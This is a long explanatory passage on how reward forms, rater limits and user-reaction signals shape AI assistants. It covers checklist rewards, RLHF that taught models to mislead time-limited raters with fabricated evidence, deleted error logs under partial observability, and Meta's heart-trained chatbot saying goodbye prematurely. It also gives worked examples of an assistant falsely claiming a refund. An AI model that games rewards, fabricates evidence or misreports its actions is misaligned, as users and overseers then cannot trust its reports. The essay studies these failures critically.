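The main advantage of a checklist is that a person or model with the relevant knowledge can answer the hard question in advance, but any mistakes they make also end up in the reward. One science question in *Rubrics as Rewards* is about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The word also appears in the checklist, where 4 of the 24 available points are for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility.

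All these outcome items concern what the reply contains. A physician can decide in advance what advice is right, but nobody can know at that point whether an assistant will actually issue a refund.

### Assertive wording and the halo effect

A correctness item on a form is useful only if raters check the facts before they answer it. Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects the answer. They gave five language models hidden instructions to write in a cautious and uncertain way or an authoritative and persuasive way. Two other instructions varied how complex the language was, and some outputs had no instruction. Crowdworkers marked each of 1,500 outputs for errors, with advice to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Because tone might also change how many errors the models made, the three researchers checked 300 outputs themselves. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out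 refusals:

| Style of the reply | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive replies, but the researchers found the most there. A reward based on the crowdworkers' answers would therefore favor assertive replies as more accurate, even though the researchers found them wrong twice as often as cautious ones. The cautious replies were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

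The researchers' figures come from a small sample. If they divided the 300 outputs evenly among the five styles, the difference between cautious and assertive replies is only seven or eight outputs. They also say that their own judgments weren't strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive replies that neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap.

This resembles the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920 after studying how army officers rated their men. Hosking and colleagues found more direct evidence of it when they paired a normal reply with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. The misplaced reply deserved a low mark for relevance, but it was no more likely than the normal one to contain false statements. Crowdworkers still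 marked it as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often.

Raters didn't mark the response down for repetition, formatting or refusal, which are easier to see. They also agreed least about factual errors, with an agreement score of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals. The halo effect may therefore be strongest on the items that are hardest to check, which are often about outcomes.

A form that weights manner and correctness equally can still reward mostly manner if manner influences the correctness scores. Suppose 80% of each correctness score comes from the reply's manner (M) and 20% from its actual correctness (O). The total is then 0.5M + 0.5(0.8M + 0.2O) = 0.9M + 0.1O. These are the weights of the manner-heavy form in the earlier effort example, but the developer would believe the form had equal weights.

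Specific questions have some effect. Raters who checked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that reflected those errors more closely, though this only helps with errors they notice.

In the same data, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways.

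### The same replies on three forms

The choice of form can change which reply wins. Suppose that a customer has reported a broken kettle and the assistant could send any of three replies:

- **Reply A** apologizes warmly and says that everything is taken care of and a refund is on its way. The assistant has not issued one.
- **Reply B** has no apology. It says that the shop has refunded $35 to the customer's card, gives a reference number, says the money will take three to five days and warns the customer not to use the kettle. All of this is true.
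- **Reply C** contains the same details as B and a warm apology, but the assistant has invented the reference number and issued no refund.

The manner-only form scores courtesy, empathy and clarity from 1 to 5. One real example of this kind of form is a rubric in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants. It covers brevity, clarity and neutral tone, and conversations too short to judge get a 4 by default.

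Raters use the attribute form to score helpfulness, correctness and coherence from 0 to 4. In the example, the rater can't see the payment system, so A is assumed to get one more point than B for correctness because of its friendly tone.

The checklist gives 5 points for stating the amount refunded, 4 for a reference number, 3 for the date to expect the money, 3 for the safety warning and 1 for an apology. It subtracts 10 for claiming an action the assistant didn't take.

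| Form | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner only (out of 15) | 14 | 9 | 15 |
| Attributes (out of 12) | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Checklist, grader sees only the text | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Checklist, grader also sees the payment record | 0 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

A beats B on the first two forms but loses to it on the checklist. C, a more detailed lie, wins on every form until the grader can see the payment record. Even then it scores 0.38, because it still gets points for describing a refund that doesn't exist.

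### Training on checklists

Gunjal and colleagues compared a single score with a checklist as a training reward. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical prompts and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training. The grader returned one score from 1 to 10 in every case, so only the information given to the grader differed.

| What the grader saw besides the prompt and reply | Score after training |
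|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best checklist added 12 points to the score. A reference answer alone added about 8, so much of the benefit may have come from telling the grader what a good answer contains. A related experiment used the same four criteria for every prompt: correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. These did worse than checklists for individual prompts because the correctness item didn't specify what a correct answer to each question would be.

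Checklist training also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to training on the single score, so some of the gain was in getting answers right. The HealthBench gain is weaker evidence of this because HealthBench uses checklists too, and a model trained on them might only have learned to do well on that kind of test.

### Learning to satisfy the wording

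Later experiments found that models also learn to satisfy the wording of a checklist without improving their answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes: graders who apply the checklist badly and checklists that leave out something important.

One study tracked the criteria that a model newly met during training, according to its grader, and had three stronger AI models check them. With a weak grader, the share of these new successes that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often gave credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or just mentioned the right topic.

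The strong grader didn't solve the other problem. The three judges preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the medical checklist, but preferred the untrained model's reply on 78.4% when they couldn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

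Mahmoud and colleagues think the checklists' content may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% was for avoiding faults or for criteria that required the grader to check whether a claim was true. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could mislead.

This evidence is correlational, and the final judges were also AI models. But it suggests that removing questions about warmth and politeness wouldn't by itself stop a form from rewarding appearances, because a long reply that mentions every relevant topic looks competent whether or not it would help anyone.

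*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the way developers add up the points. The reward is usually a weighted sum, so a reminder to drink water can add as many points as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and the reminder is much easier to produce. In the hemophilia example, a reply that gave the right dose and mentioned fluids but never mentioned emergency help would score (8 + 7 − 10)/25 = 0.2.

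The researchers demonstrated the problem by editing an untrained model's replies to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on such a reward. The model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its replies became four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

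Cutting the replies by 42% didn't restore the lost score, so length wasn't the whole explanation. Grouping the criteria helped more, raising the score on the physician criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A reply earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care, so a model gains little by meeting the easy criteria and missing the hard one.

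The damage also depended on the task. Two AI judges that didn't see the checklists preferred the untrained model's medical replies, but both almost always preferred the trained model's writing. Much of what users want from writing is visible to a reader, so a form that rewards visible qualities may do little harm there.

Other researchers have tried to make checklists harder to exploit. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of the score fall while the total rises, because models favor the qualities with the most criteria. Their method compares replies on each quality separately. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides random criteria at each training step so that the model can't optimize for one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the list for defects before training begins.

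None of these changes would let a grader tell reply B from reply C, since the only difference that matters is in the payment system. PhysicianBench, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it, comes closer to catching this kind of difference. An assistant works in a simulated hospital record system, and the test checks both whether the record changed and how the assistant explained its work. A case counts as a success only if it passes every check.

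### Forms with preset reasons

Ordinary users rarely see a long checklist, but many products ask them to pick from a list of reasons after they give a rating. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied such a form for AI overviews, the summaries that search engines display above their results. Users of a commercial search engine rated an overview from 1 to 5. Those who gave it a 4 or 5 then chose from preset reasons for satisfaction, such as "Relevant", "Comprehensive" and "Trustworthy", while those who gave it a 1 to 3 chose from preset reasons for dissatisfaction, such as "Too Verbose" and "Not What I Wanted".

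The rating determines which reasons a user can report. Someone who gives a 4 to a useful overview with one wrong date is shown only reasons for satisfaction, while someone who gives a neutral 3 is shown only complaints. Users can also choose "Trustworthy" without opening any of the sources, so it records an impression.

Across 1,318 searches in the test data, users' satisfaction with an AI overview had almost no correlation with automatic measures of its faithfulness to its sources (0.03 to 0.08), and a higher correlation with measures of whether it addressed the question (0.23 to 0.32). The automatic measures are imperfect, so the true relationship with faithfulness could be stronger. But users can easily see whether an overview is on topic, while checking it against its sources takes the reading that the overview is supposed to save them. Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction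 as a direct reward for training AI overviews.

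## Raters asked about correctness without time to check

Some forms ask only whether an answer is correct, and raters may even earn more for judging correctly. This helps little if they can't check the answer in the time allowed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with raters who had only minutes per answer. Raters approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, although its accuracy hardly improved. A later replication found serious flaws in the training, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared.

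### Three minutes for a long story

The first task was reading comprehension. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. The correct answer came from three to five people who had read the passage with no time limit. The raters were 35 experienced readers hired online. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read it all. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

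In the second task, the model wrote programs to solve puzzles, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether each program worked. They could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the puzzle's official tests, which averaged 34 per puzzle.

During training, Wen and colleagues used automatic rewards in place of raters. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise, because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward's correlation with raters' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

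The models were Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, small models from 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
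| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy fell 1.8 points, from about 52% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Accuracy barely rose in the other two settings. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more often than chance.

The raters were as careful with the trained model as with the original. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions. In the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most raters, between 71% and 90% depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

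The raters' comments help explain why. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued consistently for its choice, even when it was wrong. It defended wrong answers with passages that seemed to support them or with invented evidence. One argument about open-access journals contained fabricated statistics, and the rater gave them as a reason for agreeing.

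The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters had trouble following them and relied on running tests. The programs often passed every test a rater wrote. In one case, the rater judged the trained model's program correct even though it passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of them but failed the rater's first test.

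### What the replication found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports on an attempt to build on this work. The trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, to about 98% of the reading questions, probably because the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that more than 86% of the cut versions lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model's input did not include any of the story.

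The model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and almost the only way to raise its reward was to argue more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena setting with the full story available to both the model and the reward model. They had to switch to Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts longer texts, and they also had it reason before choosing an answer. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

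In a reply published with the replication, Wen and colleagues said that many training setups cut long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real raters, who have no time to check long documents. The second point is reasonable, because a reward model without the story is much like a user who rates a summary without opening the source. But it doesn't justify cutting the story for the model being trained, since that left the model almost no honest way to improve.

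The replication covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human ratings. In the programming task, the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, so the programming result is less in doubt than the reading results.

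The human ratings are still informative about persuasion, because the trained model's arguments fooled the raters more often even though they had the full story. But the experiment doesn't show that RLHF usually has this effect when the model and the reward model can both see the evidence.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with satisfaction ratings. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies got a perfect score from the evaluator, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements).

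### When success and failure look the same

Raters with three minutes see only part of the evidence, and sometimes all of it is hidden from them. Lang and colleagues call this *partial observability*. The example below uses invented numbers and combines their case of hidden installation errors with a second case about long logs.

Suppose half of an assistant's installations fail. A success with a short, clean log is worth 10 to the user. A failure is worth 0 if the error message is visible and −5 if the assistant deletes the message, because the user then relies on software that isn't there. A deleted error leaves the same clean log as a success, so the rater has to give both the same score. If the rater believes that a share q of clean logs come from failures, that score is 10(1 − q) − 5q, or 10 − 15q.

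The assistant can also print a long log that proves the installation worked. Having to read the log lowers the value of a success to the user from 10 to 9, and the rater scores that success 9.

| Rater's suspicion (q) | Score for a clean short log | Highest-scoring choice after a success | Highest-scoring choice after a failure | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.25 | Short log | Delete the error | 2.5 |
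| 0.2 | 7 | Long log | Delete the error | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | −2 | Long log | Show the error | 4.5 |

The best policy is to print short logs and show every error, which gives an average value of 5. Training doesn't produce this policy at any level of suspicion. It rewards deleting errors whenever q is below 2/3 and printing long logs whenever q is above 1/15, so at least one distortion always occurs, and both occur when q is between 1/15 and 2/3.

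Lang and colleagues call the deleted errors *deceptive inflation*. A policy does this if it makes raters overestimate its results more than the best policy does and also gets a higher score. They call the needless long logs *overjustification*, in which a policy makes raters underestimate its results less than the best policy does but delivers less true value. They proved that if RLHF prefers a worse policy to the truly best one, the preferred policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

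It also assumes that the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the assistant changes. A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would score it correctly on average. In the example, if the assistant deletes every error and prints only short logs, half of its clean logs hide a failure. A rater who knew this would give each log 2.5, which is the correct average score. Lang and colleagues consider that much knowledge unrealistic.

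### Wrong answers and refusals

Raters can easily see when an assistant says it doesn't know an answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) compared how satisfied people are with such refusals and with false answers.

The researchers showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, on topics such as health, law and finance, with replies that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Some replies were correct, and others were *hallucinations*, plausible but false answers that the researchers had requested. One group saw nine correct replies and nine hallucinations. The other groups also saw two or four refusals, and in some of these groups the refusals included a brief reason, such as that the assistant had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

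| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

People had some sense that the false answers were worse. On a separate accuracy scale from 1 to 5, they gave false answers about 3.1 on average and correct ones about 3.9. But they still found the false answers much more satisfying than refusals.

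A reward based on these ratings would train an assistant to guess rather than refuse. A guess with probability p of being right scores about 2.98 + 0.77p, so even a guess certain to be wrong scores about 2.98. A plain refusal scores 1.23, and the best-rated kind of refusal scores 1.91.

Raters who recognized every false answer wouldn't completely solve this. Suppose they gave each false answer the lowest score, 1, and kept their other ratings the same. A guess with probability p of being right would then score about 1 + 2.77p on average, which beats a refusal with a reason whenever p is above 33%. In medicine or law, a guess that is wrong two times out of three could do a lot of harm.

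Participants also rated the definite answers of an assistant that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never refused. Giving a reason for refusing clearly raised satisfaction when there were two refusals, but the small increase with four could easily have been due to chance.

The study didn't train a model, so its implications for RLHF are inferred. All its questions had known answers, which makes refusing look worse than it would for a question nobody could answer. When participants rated the assistant as a whole at the end, the groups didn't differ significantly, except that people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. A form that covers a whole session may therefore put less pressure on the assistant to guess than one that appears after each reply.

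### How much better information helps

An obvious fix is to give raters more time, more information or an AI critic. More time can help only when the rater has the evidence at hand. In the reading task, the correct answers came from untimed readers, so enough time would solve the problem almost by definition, though each rating would cost much more. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so we can't tell from their results how much an extra five minutes would help.

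The best evidence on information comes from the replication, in which accuracy rose from near chance to 72% with access to the full story. That is a large gain, but the model still got more than a quarter of two-choice questions wrong. Chandna and colleagues gave the story to the model and the reward model at the same time, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the better-informed reward.

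As an extreme case, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers. Accuracy rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the imitation rewards. But approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the reward depended only on choosing the right answer, so the model didn't learn to explain its choices well, and raters were often unsure. A developer who compared these models by approval alone might well have picked a less accurate one.

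Another approach is to keep the same raters and correct for what they can't see. Lang and colleagues simulated this by giving the training algorithm an exact description of the rater's beliefs. In four test cases where ordinary RLHF failed, the corrected version found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the fourth because some outcomes always looked identical to the rater, so the algorithm couldn't learn from the ratings how much each was worth. Real developers would also have to estimate their raters' beliefs, which differ from person to person.

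There is less evidence on AI critics. Wen and colleagues mention written critiques, debates between models and automatically generated tests as possible aids, but didn't try any. They also note that most research on such aids hasn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. In earlier debate experiments with the same kind of reading task, judges had a tool that confirmed whether a quotation came from the story. The tool would expose invented quotations but not genuine ones chosen to mislead.

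Wen and colleagues tested one automatic detector, a small classifier run on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on programs from their own RLHF model.

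## Meta's training on heart reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. No question accompanies the heart, so each user decides what it means. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained the assistant to earn more hearts and tested the results on real users. Hearts increased, but the assistant also started saying goodbye to users who weren't ending the conversation.

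### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators, who follow researchers' guidelines, may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. The argument has some force, because a user going through a breakup knows which reply is comforting, while an annotator has to guess. Han and colleagues claim only that hearts are a practical substitute for a measure of true satisfaction.

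Meta's researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but Meta AI has enough users for this to produce a large dataset. A heart is also clearly positive, while the other signals they considered are harder to interpret. For example, someone who keeps chatting may be enjoying the conversation or may still be waiting for a useful answer.

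To check the link with long-term satisfaction, the team looked at new users' reactions on their first day and whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of still being active were 8% higher (odds ratio 1.08). The same difference in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds (1.05), and in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds (0.93). These estimates adjust for how many prompts and image requests each person made on the first day.

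The link is only a correlation. People who already like a product may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average heart rate. The strongest training in the study raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The paper gives no retention results from the live test.

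### A model that predicts hearts

The team built a dataset of a million replies from real conversations. Each example included up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the reply and whether the reply got a heart. In the raw data, a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart, so the team raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, or 100,000 examples. The reward model, based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart.

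Raters usually compare two replies to the same prompt, so the user's topic and mood are the same for both. With hearts, the reward model is trained on one reply per conversation and may credit that reply for a good mood the user was already in. Han and colleagues tested training on single replies by discarding one reply from each pair in a public set of comparisons. The reward model's accuracy dropped by only 3%. But the remaining labels still came from people who had compared two replies, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when labels depend on the user's mood.

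On 5,000 later conversations, the model ranked a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.85). It may have done this partly by recognizing the topic, because hearts were most common in a few kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI and personal writing.

High-scoring replies were often emotional, empathetic farewells. One told the user that kindness could overcome the toughest challenges and that they were loved. Users had also given hearts to factual answers that seemed correct, but the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues therefore expected it to improve only tone or style.

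The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since users rarely give a heart to an assistant that turns them down. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counter this.

### Three weightings and a live test

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from models trained on annotators' judgments. For each prompt, the assistant wrote four replies, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely.

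| Version | Weights: helpfulness / safety / hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

In the live test, the team randomly assigned each user to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Per million replies, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280.

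The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The aggressive version's gain is much more certain, with an interval of 187 to 374.

The paper reports a loss of helpfulness of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. In the Bradley–Terry formula, only the gap between two scores matters. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the formula implies that annotators would prefer the baseline to the moderate version about 52% of the time and to the aggressive version about 56% of the time. Those average losses are modest, but there could still be serious failures on some prompts.

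The share of unsafe replies on a set of test prompts also rose slightly, from 11.4% to 12.8% in the moderate version and 12.7% in the aggressive one.

The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone with more exclamation marks. Reply length changed by no more than 2%, so longer replies don't explain the extra hearts. Among the ten most common uses, the rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

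In role-play and casual chat, a warm reply may be much of what the user wants, so more hearts could reflect a real benefit. Relationship support is a harder case, because someone deciding whether to leave a partner needs good advice as well as sympathy. The live test didn't measure accuracy, and other researchers have found that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate.

### Why the assistant learned to say goodbye

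People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. For example, a user writes that they have everything they need, the assistant wishes them a good day, and the user taps the heart. The user's decision to end a pleasant chat leads to both the farewell and the heart. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart.

The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, but nothing in its data showed that farewells didn't cause them. Training then rewarded the assistant for farewells, and it began saying goodbye before users had finished their conversations. In one example, the assistant replied to a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye after each message.

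Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Some of these questions were generic offers of more help, which users may not miss. But an assistant often needs to ask for information, such as the order number for a broken kettle, before it can solve a problem. If training discourages questions in general, it could make the assistant less useful even when its answers sound friendlier.

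The extra goodbyes probably account for few of the extra hearts. Even if each additional "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, the increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would add about 21 hearts per million, but the aggressive version gained 280. Other closing phrases may have added more, and the warmer tone probably explains much of the rest.

The test counted hearts per reply, so goodbyes could also raise the result by ending chats sooner, even if users left the same number of hearts. Chats would have to be about 22% shorter to produce the whole 28% gain. Han and colleagues give no figures for conversation length, so the size of this effect is unknown. They do warn that this kind of reward hacking may improve short-term reactions at the expense of long-term engagement.

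### How good the predictions were

The reward model predicted real users' behavior, which is the strongest evidence for the method. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the assistant on their replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions when Meta had tested those versions on users. With only ten versions, the uncertainty range is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a high correlation.

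The correlation largely held when Meta trained versions directly for hearts, which it had not done with any of those ten. The predicted score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while the actual rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, the measured reward kept rising after the true reward had started to fall.

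A company that wants a friendlier assistant could make a reasonable case for the moderate version. It probably earned more hearts and lost little helpfulness, and Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in it.

The reward model predicts hearts, and the live test confirmed that users left more of them, but neither measures whether the assistant's advice worked. Han and colleagues say that the model mainly captures positive tone. They recommend using it to approve new versions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

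The moderate version changed in the same way, but the change was harder to notice in individual conversations. When the researchers read its replies, they didn't find it repeating goodbyes as the aggressive version did, but its use of "bye" had almost tripled and its follow-up questions had fallen by about half.

### A constraint instead of a weighted sum

As a remedy, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. In a weighted sum, enough warmth can make up for a less helpful reply. Under this constraint, warmth can't make up for a helpfulness score below the minimum.

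Suppose a customer asks where their refund is. A request for the order number scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.1 for predicted hearts, while a farewell wishing the customer a wonderful day scores 0.5 and 0.9. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and hearts a weight of 0.3, the request gets 0.59 and the farewell gets 0.62, so training favors the farewell. If hearts count only when helpfulness is at least 0.7, the farewell drops to 0.35 and the request scores higher. When the customer is leaving, a farewell could score 0.8 for helpfulness and keep its reward for hearts.

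Han and colleagues' own training was even more permissive than this weighted sum. They used separate prompts for each reward, so only the heart model scored replies to the heart prompts. A needless goodbye in those replies did not directly reduce the helpfulness reward. The only restraints were the helpfulness training on other prompts and the penalty for drifting from the original model.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general approach to imposing a minimum, which is to optimize one main objective while requiring the others to meet set thresholds. Another method, explained in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adjusts the weights during training. It puts more weight on a requirement when the model violates it and returns to the main task once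 the model complies.

Meta already had a version of this idea. Han and colleagues adapted their training method from *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with their paper. In that method, automatic judges check each reply, and in one variant a reply that fails any check gets a reward of zero. *The Perfect Blend* argues that no fixed set of weights suits every prompt. For example, a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work for ordinary requests but produce risky answers to dangerous ones.

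Xu and colleagues trained a model on several tasks at once, including one that rewarded replies users were likely to approve of. Training with PPO (a standard RLHF algorithm) and no judges reduced the model's success rate on a set of simple programming problems from 51% to 0.2%. Training with judges, including one that ran the code, raised it to 63%. Both models scored 0.81 for predicted user engagement, so in this case the judges didn't make the assistant less appealing.

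The two models also differed in how they were trained, but a further experiment suggests that the judges mattered. When Xu and colleagues removed only the judges, coding performance again dropped sharply after about 180 training steps. The PPO model could still solve 62% of the problems when the prompt included four worked examples, so it probably hadn't forgotten how to program.

But this didn't test what Han and colleagues propose. The coding judge checked whether programs worked, not whether friendly replies were helpful, and a factual-accuracy judge covered only some of the general-chat prompts.

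In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared constraints and weights more directly. They trained a small reasoning model on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and reducing its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often the model went over the limit.

Liu and colleagues then paid the length reward only when the answer was correct. These are the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using their own training algorithm:

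| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Separate rewards for correctness and length | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With separate rewards, the model's answers became shorter but less accurate. The condition reversed the loss of accuracy and still prevented most overlong answers. Like length, warmth may be easier to produce than a good answer. If so, a condition would be more useful than a lower weight.

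A computer can check a mathematical answer, but Han and colleagues' helpfulness score predicts annotators' judgments. It would probably catch a goodbye in the middle of a conversation, but would be much less likely to catch a warm, plausible promise of a refund that the assistant never issued.

### Meta's later work on character chatbots

Another Meta team decided not to train directly on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people talk to for entertainment and company. The team built models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user continued within ten minutes, but concluded that these models were too easy to exploit for direct use in reinforcement learning.

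Some of its reasons closely match the problems with hearts. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. They also often didn't react to a clarifying question and waited for the final answer. The reward model therefore learned to score long answers above clarifying questions, which may help explain why Han and colleagues' assistants asked fewer questions. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

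Nie and colleagues kept only the predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation, and used them to help select training examples. Their main reward came from trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies.

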